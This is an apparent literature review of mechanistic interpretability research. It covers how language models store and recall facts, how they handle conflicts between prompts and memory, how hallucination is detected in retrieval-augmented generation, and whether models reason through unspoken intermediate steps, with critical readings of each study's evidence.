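Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, used a form of denoising that needs only one prompt, such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which GPT-2 XL completes with "Seattle". To make the model fail, they added random noise to the embeddings of "Space Needle". They then restored one activation at a time and measured how far the probability of "Seattle" recovered. Over 1,000 statements, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the residual stream in layer 15 at the last token of the subject recovered 8.7 points. At that token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, and restoring attention outputs recovered only 1.6. Attention mattered more at the end of the prompt. Meng and colleagues inferred that MLPs in the middle layers work as a memory that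 takes in a vector for the subject and returns its stored properties, and that attention in later layers copies these properties to the position of the answer.

In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) traced how information travels through GPT-2 XL and the larger GPT-J by blocking attention from the last position to chosen earlier positions, several layers at a time. For a prompt such as "Beats Music is owned by", they found three steps.

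First, early MLPs enrich the vector at the last token of the subject. Geva and colleagues projected this vector onto the vocabulary and compared the 50 highest-scoring tokens with words from Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. In the later layers, nearly half of the tokens matched. Switching off ten consecutive early MLPs in GPT-2 XL cut this share by about 88%, while switching off attention cut it by less than 30%. A decoder processes "Beats Music" before it reaches "is owned by", so the vector has to contain many properties of the subject.

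Next, information about the relation moves to the last position. Blocking this movement lowered the probability of the answer by 35% to 45%. Finally, in higher layers, attention heads extract the answer from the subject's vector, and blocking this step lowered the probability by up to 60%. In GPT-2 XL, at least one attention layer wrote the final answer as its top token for 68.2% of the queries, compared with 31.3% for MLPs. The answer's average rank in the subject's vector was about 1,000, so attention does more than copy the vector's top token.

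This account gives more weight to early MLPs than the earlier one did, and it places part of the knowledge in attention. For 30.2% of the extractions in GPT-2 XL, the weights of some attention head already mapped a token of the subject to the answer. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) confirms the importance of early MLPs in GPT-type models but finds that Qwen-type models rely more on attention. The earlier account is still influential. In *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) start from the idea that lower and middle MLPs support recall, though they look only for associations and make no causal claims.

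### Does tracing predict where an edit will work?

Meng and colleagues tested their hypothesis by rewriting facts. Their method, ROME, treats the second matrix W of an MLP as a memory that returns a value v for a key k. To move the Space Needle to Paris, they compute a key for "Space Needle", search for a value that makes the model answer "Paris", and change the matrix to

W′ = W + (v − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

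Multiplying W′ by k gives exactly v. The matrix C describes the keys that occur in ordinary text, and including it keeps the change to other memories small. In GPT-2 XL, 99.8% of the edits on a standard test produced the new answer.

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) found that tracing, which is meant to show where a model stores a fact, barely helped predict where edits to that fact would succeed. Across 652 facts in GPT-J, the choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in the success of ROME's edits, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%. In layer 6, ROME's default, edits were slightly less successful for facts with a stronger tracing effect (a correlation of −0.13).

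ROME's average success was above 96% in every layer Hase and colleagues tested except the last, so there was little variation to explain. But they report similar results for other editing methods, models and datasets. They also designed an editing task to resemble tracing, with noise added to the subject. Tracing predicted success on this task to some extent, but always editing an early-to-middle layer still worked better than using tracing to choose the layer.

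A likely reason is that an edit can succeed by adding a strong enough vector for "Paris" at a point where later layers can still use it, without replacing the original memory. A successful edit is therefore poor evidence that the model had stored the fact in the edited layer.

### Two answers in one prompt

*Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models* (Yu, Merullo and Pavlick, 2023) tests how models answer when the prompt contradicts what they remember. Each of its 62,992 prompts states a false capital, such as London for Poland, and then asks for the country's capital. The study mainly used the Pythia models, whose training text is public. The more often a country occurred in the training text, the more often Pythia-1.4b gave the capital it remembered. It was also less likely to repeat a false capital that was common in the training text. Larger models gave the remembered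 capital more often than smaller ones.

To find the heads responsible, they projected each head's output onto the remembered city and the city in the prompt, then took the difference between the two logits. Head 15.7 in Pythia-1.4b consistently gave the remembered city the higher logit. Multiplying its value vectors by −0.7 raised the share of answers that followed the prompt from 26% to 86.2% and lowered the share that came from memory from 43% to 4%.

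This is a large effect for one head, but the negative factor makes it hard to interpret. A factor of 0 would switch the head off, whereas −0.7 reverses its output, making "Warsaw" less likely. At least 17 points of the gain must also have come from prompts where the model had previously given neither city, because it had given the remembered one for only 43%. The experiment shows that the head can control the answer, but not that it normally decides between the supplied and remembered ones. Its weights mostly promote geographical words. When Yu and colleagues applied the same change to CounterFact, a dataset of many kinds of facts, both the remembered and the supplied answers became less common.

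*Competition of Mechanisms* (Ortu, Jin and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-2 small on 10,000 prompts based on CounterFact, such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". The model continued with the false answer in 96% of cases. The researchers used the logit lens to track the true answer, "Apple", and the false one, "Google", through the layers. In the early layers, "Apple" was strongest at the subject and "Google" at the position where the prompt states it. Later, both grew stronger at the last position, where "Google" pulled ahead after the fifth layer. Attention contributed more to its lead than MLPs did.

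Two heads, 10.7 and 11.10, accounted for about 70% of the total contribution against the false answer. They attend to "Google" and lower its logit, rather than attending to "iPhone" and promoting "Apple". Callum McDougall and colleagues had already described both as heads that suppress copying. When Ortu and colleagues multiplied these heads' attention to "Google" by five, the share of true answers rose from 4% to 50%.

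### Other prompts and a newer model

Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025) reproduced the main results for GPT-2 small and Pythia-6.9B in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*. They first filtered the data again, because GPT-2 small could recall the right answer for only 5,179 of the 10,000 original prompts. They then changed the wording, the subject matter and the model.

In the original prompts, the second sentence is a word-for-word repeat of the first, so an induction head can complete it. Replacing the second sentence with a question ("What company developed iPhone?") raised the share of true answers in GPT-2 small from 5% to 50%, about as much as changing the two heads did.

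Combining the question with the change to the heads gives the clearest evidence of what they do. Of 4,329 prompts, the number that produced the false answer fell from 2,171 to 175. But only 593 more prompts produced the true answer, while about 1,400 more produced neither. The heads suppress the supplied word, and the rest of the model determines whether the remembered word replaces it.

The table gives the percentage of prompts that produced the answer each intervention was meant to favour.

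| Study | Model and prompt | Intervention | Favoured answer | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | Pythia-1.4b, capitals | head 15.7 reversed | supplied | 26 | 86 |
| Yu and colleagues | Pythia-1.4b, capitals | head 15.7 strengthened | remembered | 43 | 50 |
| Ortu and colleagues | GPT-2 small, repeated sentence | two heads, attention × 5 | remembered | 4 | 50 |
| Ortu and colleagues | Pythia-6.9B, repeated sentence | three heads, attention × 5 | remembered | 30 | 50 |
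| Dotsinski and colleagues | GPT-2 small, question | two heads, attention × 5 | remembered | 50 | 64 |
| Dotsinski and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B, repeated sentence | two heads, attention × 5 | remembered | 15 | 22 |

In Llama 3.1 8B, only head 27.20 stood out as favouring the false answer, and switching it off had a similarly small effect. The model may spread this computation over more heads, or the logit lens may have missed the important ones, since it measures only a head's direct contribution to the answer. Path patching could distinguish between these explanations.

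The subject matter also affects the result. Over half of the prompts for GPT-2 small concern vehicles or electronics, and most of these ask which company makes a product. The product's name often contains the answer, as in "Honda Aviator" or "Microsoft Office 2007", so a model can answer correctly by copying from the name. After the change to the two heads, true answers outnumbered false ones only in these two categories and in internet and telecommunications. Much of the apparent recall may therefore be the model copying from the product's name instead of copying the false answer in the prompt.

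### Measuring the two sources in retrieval-augmented generation

In retrieval-augmented generation, a system fetches documents and places them in the prompt so that a language model can base its answer on them. The answer may still include claims that the documents don't support. In *ReDeEP*, Sun, Zang and colleagues (2024) studied cases where this happened even though the retrieved text was accurate and relevant. They defined one score for the model's use of the documents and another for its use of stored knowledge.

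Each attention head has an external context score for every token the model writes. The score is the cosine similarity between two vectors: the average of the final-layer vectors of the 10% of document tokens to which the head attends most, and the final-layer vector at the position where the model writes the token. A low score can mean that the head attended to the wrong text or that later layers lost the information the head retrieved.

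The parametric knowledge score estimates how much stored knowledge an MLP contributes. It is the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the vocabulary distributions that the logit lens gives just before and just after the MLP. A large divergence counts as a large contribution.

Sun and colleagues compared supported and unsupported answers from Llama-2-7B-chat in RAGTruth, a dataset with human annotations. In supported answers, 1,006 of the 1,024 attention heads had higher context scores than in unsupported ones, while the late MLPs had higher knowledge scores in unsupported answers. The researchers also disturbed the attention of copying heads and amplified the late MLPs. Both changes made the model's supported answers less likely, and had a larger effect than the same changes to other heads and MLPs. These results show that the components affect how likely supported answers are, but not that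 they caused the unsupported ones.

The scores measure less than their names imply, and Sun and colleagues call them proxies. When almost every head has a higher context score, the cause is probably something the heads share, such as an answer that stays close to the document's wording. The knowledge score counts any change an MLP makes, including one based on information from the document. It was also lower when the model knew the right answer than when it produced an unsupported one. A high knowledge score may therefore reflect a prediction that is still changing in the late layers more than it reflects a strong memory.

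To detect unsupported answers, ReDeEP adds up the knowledge scores of selected MLPs and subtracts the context scores of selected heads, with a fitted weight for each sum. One version works token by token, while the other compares whole chunks of text and uses a separate embedding model to measure their similarity. The table gives the AUC, the probability that an unsupported answer gets a higher score than a supported one, which would be 0.5 for random guessing.

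| Model and dataset | ReDeEP, tokens | ReDeEP, chunks | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, RAGTruth | 0.733 | 0.746 | 0.729 |
| Llama-2-7B, Dolly | 0.688 | 0.795 | 0.711 |
| Llama-3-8B, RAGTruth | 0.752 | 0.729 | 0.709 |
| Llama-3-8B, Dolly | 0.670 | 0.735 | 0.704 |

Detection is useful but far from reliable. Even in the best result here, the detector ranks about one pair in five in the wrong order. On Dolly, the token version, which uses only the model's own activations, does worse than the best competing method for both models. The chunk version's advantage there may come largely from the embedding model, which directly checks whether the answer resembles the passage.

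Sun and colleagues also strengthened the copying heads and weakened the late MLPs whenever the score passed a threshold. In pairwise comparisons by GPT-4o, the resulting answers were rated as having somewhat fewer unsupported claims.

### From short prompts to real documents

These results give little reason to expect that a head-level switch found with short false statements will work on retrieved documents. The switch had only a small effect in Llama 3.1 8B, and even in GPT-2 small its effect depended on the subject matter. The short prompts also make copying unusually easy, because the answer is a single token and the model has just read the same sentence. In a retrieved page, the relevant statement may use different words from the question, and the answer may take several sentences.

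ReDeEP uses realistic documents but doesn't fill this gap, because it doesn't isolate conflicts between text and memory. An unsupported sentence in a summary may not come from memory, since the model may never have learned anything about the subject. Both lines of research find that attention heads bring in the supplied text, and that disturbing enough of them makes answers less faithful to it. This finding concerns the model's access to the document, not how it chooses between the document and its memory when it has access to both.

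A closer test would take a real page that contradicts something the model remembers, such as the name of a company's former owner, and make a second version that differs only in the owner's name. Researchers could then patch heads between the two versions and count answers that match neither source. Outdated memories would make good test cases because the document is right, while in the "Redefine" prompts it is always wrong. Strengthening memory would help with the "Redefine" prompts but do harm when the memory is outdated, so a useful mechanism would have to respond to how trustworthy the text is. GPT-2 small showed little sign of this when Dotsinski and colleagues replaced "Redefine" with words such as "Validate", "Fact Check" and "Review". The share of true answers stayed between 1.9% and 6.4%, and "Fact Check" made the model slightly more likely to repeat the false claim.

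## Do language models reason through an unspoken intermediate step?

A language model that answers "What is the currency of the country whose capital is Tokyo?" with just "the yen" never writes "Japan", the bridge entity. For a single fact, researchers have traced a route from the subject's token through early MLPs to attention heads that extract the answer. For a two-step question, the model might need to follow such a route twice in one pass through the network, using the result of the first recall as the subject of the second.

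### Three routes to the yen

The model could first identify the bridge entity and then use it. For example, an early layer would produce Japan at the position of "Tokyo", and later layers would look up Japan's currency. Pan and colleagues describe most findings as a staged process across the model's layers.

The model could also recall a direct association between "Tokyo" and "yen". Its activations may still represent Japan, but the answer wouldn't depend on that representation.

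The model could instead add up partial evidence. The word "currency" raises the scores of the yen, the sol and many others, "Tokyo" raises the scores of Japanese things in general, and a partial representation of Japan adds a little more. The yen then gets the highest total, even though no layer has finished identifying Japan before another starts looking up its currency.

These routes predict different results.

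| Test | Resolve Japan, then use it | Direct association | Partial evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the internal trace of Japan with that of Peru | the sol | the yen | the sol gains and the yen loses, and the higher total wins |
| Make the same replacement after the later layers have used Japan | the yen | the yen | a smaller shift than before |
| Ask about a pair that never occurs together in the training text | correct if the model knows both facts | wrong, apart from guesses | correct if the trace of the bridge is strong enough |
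| Decode the activations layer by layer | Japan before the yen | the yen, with or without Japan | either order |

A model may use several routes for the same question, so the results of an experiment can be a mixture.

### Recalling Japan and using it

In *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (2024), Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues tested the two steps separately in LLaMA-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. They used 45,595 unfinished sentences of 52 types. In that form, the Tokyo question would become "The currency of the country whose capital is Tokyo is".

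For the first step, they applied the logit lens at the end of the description, here the token "Tokyo", and measured the log probability of "Japan", the bridge entity. They compared this with the result for a prompt whose description refers to a different entity, such as one with Lima in place of Tokyo. At the best layer, the original description gave the bridge entity a higher log probability for 71% of prompts in the smallest model and 78% in the largest, compared with 50% expected by chance.

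To test the second step, they nudged the residual stream at "Tokyo" in the direction that raises the score of "Japan" fastest. They checked whether this moved the output closer to the model's output for "The currency of Japan is". At the best layer, the output moved closer for 64% of prompts in the smallest model and 61% in the largest. Larger models therefore recalled the bridge entity more often but did not use it more.

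Both steps succeeded for up to 46% of prompts in the smallest model, compared with 25% by chance. But the steps succeeded separately at rates of 71% and 64%, so both would succeed about 45% of the time even if they were unrelated. The comparison is rough because the rates peak in different layers, but it gives little evidence that the model uses Japan more on the prompts where it recalls Japan.

The results vary widely around these averages, depending on the type of question. In the largest model, the joint rate exceeded 64% for 12 of the 52 types, which Yang and colleagues count as strong evidence. The second test has another weakness. It records only whether a tiny nudge helps, so a route through Japan would pass whether it contributed a hundredth of the answer or all of it. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the pathway they study may not be the main one determining the output.

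### Hopping too late

Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, studied the order of the steps in six LLaMA and Pythia models. For each model, they removed questions it could answer from an incomplete prompt, such as "The currency of Tokyo is". This filter would probably remove the Tokyo question. They then compared questions the model answered correctly with questions it got wrong even though it could recall both facts.

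Patchscopes decoded the bridge entity at the end of the first step's description in 41% to 78% of cases, mostly from early layers. The answer appeared in later layers, at the last token of the prompt. For questions that LLaMA 2 13B answered correctly, the bridge entity appeared on average at layer 7.7 of 40 and the answer at layer 16.9.

They also looked for information moving between these two positions, by blocking attention from one to the other and by searching for the bridge at the last token. At least one of their methods detected movement in 78% to 97% of the correctly answered cases, mostly in the middle layers. This result doesn't favour the staged account over the others, because under all of them the last token must receive information about Tokyo before it can produce the yen.

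The final step differed from the recall of single facts, for which Geva and colleagues had found that attention layers wrote the answer more often than MLPs did. In Biran and colleagues' two-step questions, MLPs wrote it more often in all six models.

They suggest that these failures happen because a model can resolve the bridge too late. If the model identifies Japan only in layer 20, but its knowledge of Japan's currency is in layer 10, it has already passed the layer it needs. The timing supports this in four of the six models, where the bridge appeared later on average in failed questions than in successful ones. In the other two, it appeared slightly earlier.

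They tested the explanation with a method they call back-patching:

1. Run the prompt and save the residual stream at one position in a later layer, such as layer 20.
2. Run the same prompt again, and overwrite the residual stream at the same position in an earlier layer, such as layer 8, with the saved vector.
3. Let the model continue from there and generate its answer.

If the saved vector contains Japan, the layers after the eighth get another chance to retrieve the country's currency. The researcher adds no information about the answer and changes no weights. Back-patching corrected between 32% and 66% of the failures, depending on the model and the position.

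These figures are upper limits, because Biran and colleagues counted a question as repaired if any pair of layers produced the right answer, and a model with 32 layers has 496 such pairs. Since the model knew both facts, the right answer may often have been a close runner-up, and some patches could have moved it into first place by chance. Patching in vectors from unrelated prompts would show how often that happens. Accuracy stayed at 100% on the questions the model had originally answered correctly, but this doesn't show that back-patching is usually harmless, since one harmless pair per question is enough. Biran and colleagues acknowledge that back-patching isn't a practical way to improve answers unless someone can choose the layers in advance.

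Pan and colleagues' survey describes a related method that avoids the search over pairs. Researchers added a mechanism that lets lower layers reuse information from higher layers at other positions, and two-step accuracy improved substantially. The same work identified a cause of failure other than the bridge entity appearing too late. Late features can promote the bridge entity so strongly that it outweighs the answer, so the model would reply "Japan" instead of "the yen".

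### Removing the shortcuts

Biran and colleagues' filter removes questions that a model can answer from an incomplete prompt, but it doesn't check whether the model could have learned to associate the starting point with the answer from its training text. Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, removed every question whose starting point and answer occurred together in any of 4.8 billion documents. These documents came from six public collections and stood in for the models' training data, which most developers don't publish. The Tokyo question would be removed. A question that passes might ask for the national anthem of the country where a little-known university is located.

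The resulting dataset, SOCRATES, has 7,232 questions. For each of 41 models, the researchers kept only the questions for which the model knew both facts. They excluded questions whose answers the model could guess without the starting point, and cases in which it wrote the intermediate answer before the final one. A model's latent composability is the share of the remaining questions it answered correctly.

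Results depended heavily on the type of bridge entity. Without writing out the steps, the best models exceeded 80% when the bridge was a country but reached only about 6% when it was a year, as in "The winner of the Nobel Prize in Literature in [a person's] birth year was". The models did much better on both types when they wrote out the steps. Without written steps, larger models did only slightly better than smaller ones.

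The success with countries is good evidence that these models do not rely on direct association alone, because they had probably never read the starting point and the answer in the same document. The result held when Yang, Kassner and colleagues extended this check to the whole web with Google Search. By their counts, however, only 166 questions have a country as the bridge, while 6,975, or 96% of the dataset, have a year. An average over SOCRATES therefore almost entirely reflects how models handle years.

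The imbalance also complicates comparisons with other datasets. Pan and colleagues report that performance falls by nearly a factor of three without the shortcuts. Part of such a drop could come from a change in the mix of questions, because the filter removes far more questions of some types than of others.

It isn't clear why years are so hard. Yang, Kassner and colleagues cite a theoretical result that composing facts is harder for relations with many possible values, though this result applies to one-layer transformers. Another possible cause is the training text, in which a country's name is often the subject of sentences about its currency, anthem and language, while texts about a Nobel laureate mention the year only as a detail. The model might then know that someone won in 1984 without being able to get from 1984 to the winner as part of a longer computation.

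Using Patchscopes, the researchers also found that models form a clear representation of the bridge more often for the types of question they answer well. This fits the staged account, but it is a correlation across question types, and countries may be easier to decode than years.

### Dallas, Texas, Austin

The strongest test in the table is to replace the bridge entity and see whether the answer changes. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) ran this test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They used the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", where the bridge entity is Texas and the answer is Austin.

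They first drew an attribution graph, a map of how learned features influence each other and the output on one particular prompt. The method replaces the model's MLPs with a large dictionary of sparse features, similar to those of a sparse autoencoder but trained to reproduce what the MLPs compute. It keeps the attention patterns fixed at the values they had on this prompt, so that one feature's direct influence on another becomes a simple product:

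influence = activation of the earlier feature × weight of the connection to the later feature

The software then removes weak connections, and the researchers group features with similar meanings by hand. Because the attention patterns are fixed, the graph can't show why a head attended to "Dallas". The graph also describes the substitute network, so hypotheses drawn from it need testing in the original model.

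In the Dallas graph, features for "Dallas" activate features for Texas, and the word "capital" activates features that promote the names of capitals in general. Together, these two groups promote "Austin". "Dallas" also connects directly to the features that promote "Austin", bypassing the Texas features.

To test whether the model used the intermediate step, Lindsey and colleagues replaced the Texas features with California features from a similar prompt about a Californian city. The model then answered "Sacramento", although the prompt still mentioned Dallas. Direct association alone can't explain this, because the link between Dallas and Austin had not changed.

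Researchers can also change the relation in the same way. *Ordinary LLMs Implicitly Take Reasoning Steps*, a summary of this research, describes a test on the prompt "the opposite of small is". When the researchers replaced the representation of "antonym" with that of "synonym", the model answered "little" instead of "large". The model therefore seems to represent the relation separately from the word it applies to, as a reusable second step would require.

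The direct connection from "Dallas" to "Austin" means that the route through Texas isn't the only one, even in this simple case. The swap shows that the route through Texas can override the direct one, but not how much each contributes without intervention. The balance probably varies between questions. The direct route should be unusually strong here because Dallas and Austin occur together in many texts, and almost absent for a SOCRATES question about an obscure university.

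### Results that the model could put into words

Anthropic researchers returned to the subject in July 2026. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, studied newer Claude models, mainly Sonnet 4.5, with a method they call the Jacobian lens, a version of the logit lens that corrects for changes in format between layers. For each layer, they calculated how a small change in the residual stream h alters the final vector at the same and later positions, averaged over 1,000 prompts:

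J = average of (change in final vector / change in h)

reading = softmax(W × norm(J × h))

Here W is the unembedding matrix. If J is the identity matrix, this is the logit lens. The result is a ranked list of words that the vector makes the model more likely to produce, now or later in the text. Averaging over many prompts is meant to identify what the model could produce in general, rather than what one context makes it produce.

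In one example, the model was asked to copy the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall" while silently working out 3² − 2. In the middle of the word "crookedly", the reading changed from "arithmetic" and "math" in earlier layers to "nine" and then "seven", before the last layers switched to the rest of the word being copied. The intermediate result appeared before the answer in a single pass, and neither was part of the output. This is only one example, and the prompt asked the model to think about the calculation. The sequence by itself also doesn't show that the model computed seven from nine.

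Their interventions are more informative. They split a concept's vector into its J-space component, which combines a few of the lens's word directions, and a remainder. In a task where the model picks an item from a category and then names it, swapping the J-space component for that of another item put the new item among the top five outputs in 59% of trials. Swapping the remainder did so in only 5%, even though the J-space component accounted for 6–7% of the variance. When the researchers suppressed the J-space, the model still wrote fluently and recalled simple facts, but did worse on more complex reasoning.

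This pattern fits a staged process, in which the stage that infers Japan from Tokyo must represent it in a common format that the components for currencies, languages and continents can all use. Gurnee and colleagues report that once a country such as France is active in the J-space, the model can use it to recall the country's capital, currency or continent.

They call this shared format a global workspace, after a neuroscientific theory in which the brain makes selected information available to many specialised processes at once. They take no position on subjective experience. Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, neuroscientists who work on that theory, discuss the comparison in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), a commentary written after several exchanges with one of the Anthropic researchers. Independent evidence is still limited, though *J-Space*, an article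 on Hugging Face, reproduces a small example of the method on an open model. The lens covers only concepts with a single-token name. Its readings are also mostly uninterpretable in the first third of the layers, so it would probably miss Japan if a model resolved it there.

### An answer before its bridge

In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) challenge the idea that successive steps occupy successive layers. They point out that most of the evidence comes from two-step questions, and they tested questions with up to four steps in GPT-J and Llama 3 8B. The Tokyo question would gain a step if it asked about the country whose capital is a certain author's birthplace.

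They used Patchscopes to find the earliest layer at which each entity can be decoded. If the model performs the steps in order across its layers, the first bridge should appear at the subject in an earlier layer than the final answer does at the last token. The table gives their results for questions that Llama 3 8B answered correctly. The last column covers only questions for which they could decode both entities.

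| Steps in the question | First bridge, average earliest layer | Answer, average earliest layer | Questions where the answer came first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.6 | 10.1 | 37% |
| 3 | 4.1 | 4.6 | 46% |
| 4 | 5.6 | 4.2 | 70% |

In four-step questions, the answer usually became decodable before the first bridge. Liu and colleagues report no such inversion in two-step questions, which is true on average, but the answer still came first in more than a third of individual two-step cases. In GPT-J, the first bridge became decodable earlier on average even in four-step questions, at layer 5.4 compared with 9.5 for the answer.

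They propose that early MLPs recall many related facts at once, at several token positions, and that later attention layers extract the answer from what has accumulated. The probability of the answer is then a sum over routes:

P(answer) = Σ P(route) × P(answer given the route)

One route goes through each bridge in order, another recalls the answer directly, and others mix the two. In this version of the partial-evidence account, the route through each bridge is often only the most likely one. Liu and colleagues compare the answer's early appearance at the last token to an intuition that can bias the final choice.

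The evidence for inversion depends heavily on Patchscopes, where the model may complete a missing step while it processes the separate prompt. An answer decoded from layer 4 may therefore not be present there. Matches can also occur by chance. The separate prompt describes a country, an American actor and a South Korean company, which makes country names likely in the text that follows. In Biran and colleagues' procedure, a 32-layer model gets 96 attempts for every source layer (three samples for each of 32 target layers), and one match counts as success. An answer that is a common country or city could easily match at an early layer.

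Liu and colleagues recognise that outputs from early layers can be random, so they repeated the analysis after discarding the 90% of outputs least similar to the original question. The inversion for four-step questions in Llama 3 8B remained, but under one version of the filter the two values were almost equal, at 5.9 and 5.8. Decoding vectors from unrelated questions would give a better estimate of how many early answers are accidental.

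The choice of decoder can also change the apparent order. Gurnee and colleagues found that the tuned lens tends to skip unspoken intermediate results and go straight to the answer. Patchscopes, unlike the tuned lens, involves no training, so this tendency can't directly explain the inversion. But the finding shows that a method may detect two entities in a different order from the one in which the model computes them. The same objection applies to the timing evidence for the staged account.

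Liu and colleagues tested whether early recall affects the answer by copying activations from a run with a corrupted subject into the normal run. In GPT-J, corrupting the early layers at the last few tokens lowered the probability of the correct answer more than corrupting the subject's position did, and the effect grew with the number of steps. In Llama 3 8B, the model with the clearest inversion, corrupting the last tokens had much less effect than corrupting the subject. The early answer may therefore be decodable in Llama 3 8B without contributing much to its output.

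### What each account explains

The staged account better explains the swap from Texas to California because it predicts the result without further assumptions. The partial-evidence account can explain it only if the bridge's contribution outweighs all the others in the sum, which would make the two accounts nearly the same. The staged account also explains why models can answer questions about countries when the starting point and answer never appeared in the same document, and why suppressing a common format harms reasoning more than simple recall.

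Partial evidence better explains the direct connection from "Dallas" to "Austin". It also fits a result that Liu and colleagues cite, in which models still answered some multi-step questions after researchers removed the models' knowledge of the first step. If the inversion in four-step questions is real, it also counts against a strict sequence.

Back-patching doesn't help to choose between the accounts, because both predict that it will turn some failures into successes. On Biran and colleagues' account, it gives the model more layers in which to use Japan, while on Liu and colleagues' account, it strengthens the early recall of the answer. Neither account by itself predicts the gap between countries and years.

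The evidence therefore supports the view that some models, on some two-step questions, produce the bridge entity internally and rely on it, often alongside a direct association. It doesn't support the stronger claim that each step has its own band of layers and must finish before the next begins. The order in which models carry out the steps of three- or four-step questions is still unresolved.

Swapping the bridge entity at different layers could settle this without relying on when an entity becomes decodable. Researchers could take four-step questions in which Llama 3 8B shows the inversion and replace the first bridge with another entity just after the layer where the answer first appears. If the final answer changes to match the new bridge, the early answer was at most provisional, and later steps could still change it. If the final answer changes only when the bridge is replaced in an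 earlier layer, the answer was already fixed by the time of the later replacement.

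## What procedures do transformers learn when trained on reasoning tasks?

It is hard to tell whether a pretrained language model combines two facts or repeats an association from its training text, partly because outsiders rarely know what that text contained. Researchers can avoid this problem by training small transformers from scratch on artificial data, since they know every fact in the training set and can leave out chosen combinations. They can also write down the algorithm they think the model has learned and check whether each component's output matches it. Such experiments show which procedures training can produce, but not whether a large model trained on ordinary text uses them.

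### Climbing a tree from the goal

In *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer* (Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues, 2024), a transformer with six layers and one attention head per layer learned to find paths in trees. Each prompt lists the edges of a binary tree with 16 nodes, then gives a goal and the root. The model must write the path from the root to the goal, one node at a time. After training on 150,000 trees, it wrote the whole path correctly for 99.7% of 15,000 new trees.

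In a smaller, invented tree, the edges are 1→2, 1→3, 2→4, 2→5, 5→6 and 5→7, and the goal is node 6. At node 1, the model must choose between 2 and 3, and the edges there don't show which one leads to 6. Climbing from the goal involves no such choice, because no node has more than one parent. *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025), a theoretical study of the same task, likewise treats the path from goal to root as a subtask that has to come first.

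The first layer copies each edge's start node to the position of its end node, so that the position of 6 in the edge 5→6 also contains 5. It also copies the goal to the last position in the prompt. In each later layer, a "deduction head" attends to the edge that ends at the node most recently copied to the last position, and copies that edge's start node there too.

| Layer | Edge that the head finds | Node added at the last position |
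|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 6, the goal |
| 2 | 5→6 | 5 |
| 3 | 2→5 | 2 |
| 4 | 1→2 | 1, the current node |

The last position now contains the whole path, and the model outputs 2. With six layers, it can climb at most five edges this way.

To test this, Brinkmann and colleagues used causal scrubbing. If the head in layer 3 contributes only the node two edges above the goal, its output from any other tree with the same node in that place should work equally well. They swapped head outputs between such trees and calculated

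share recovered = (loss after the swap − loss of random guessing) / (loss of the trained model − loss of random guessing)

The share was close to 100% for paths of up to five edges. This is stronger evidence than ordinary patching because it tests what a head's output represents as well as whether the output matters.

For longer paths, the model also climbs from other nodes in parallel, using positions whose own content the task no longer needs, such as commas. Brinkmann and colleagues call these positions register tokens. Suppose the last position contains the partial path B→C→G and a register token contains A→E→B. Both include B, so copying the register token's path to the last position extends the path up to A. A linear probe recovered the expected partial paths from the register tokens with an F1 score of 0.93. Replacing the activations at these tokens after layer 4 had little or no effect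 on performance for paths of up to five edges but clearly reduced it for longer ones. The register tokens therefore matter for long paths, although neither test directly shows the model merging two partial paths.

The model also has a fallback that doesn't depend on the goal. Its last two heads lower the scores of leaves and raise the scores of the current node's children that have children of their own. In the invented tree, this favours 2 over 3 because 3 is a leaf.

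Brinkmann and colleagues leave open whether large language models use similar mechanisms. Their task is easier than ordinary text because each node has one token for when it starts an edge and another for when it ends one. They also analysed only prompts that list the edges from the leaves upward. The limit set by depth applies more generally. Pan and colleagues cite a proof that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can't solve inherently serial problems that need more computation as the input grows.

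### Two facts in the prompt

Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Perform Two-Hop Reasoning in Context?*, studied a simpler kind of chain. For example, given that A is the father of B and B is the father of C, the model has to name A's grandchild. Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B could solve such problems, but guessed between the two possible answers when the prompt also contained an unrelated chain.

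To find out why, the researchers trained a three-layer transformer with one head per layer on prompts containing five chains. For about 400 training steps, it also learned only to guess. Its heads added the entities that come second in a fact and subtracted those that come first. A bridge entity comes second in one fact and first in another, so its two contributions cancelled out, leaving the five end entities with roughly equal scores.

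After about 800 steps, accuracy rose abruptly to almost 100%. The first layer still copied the first entity of each fact to the position of the second. But the head in layer 2 now used the queried entity to find its bridge, and the head in layer 3 used the bridge to find the answer. Skipping all the MLPs made almost no difference.

This procedure needs k + 1 layers for k steps. A known theoretical construction needs fewer, but the model didn't learn it. Like the tree model, this model does one lookup per layer, but it works forward from the question. Each starting entity in this task belongs to only one chain, so each forward lookup has a single result. Both models may have learned to search in the direction where this is true.

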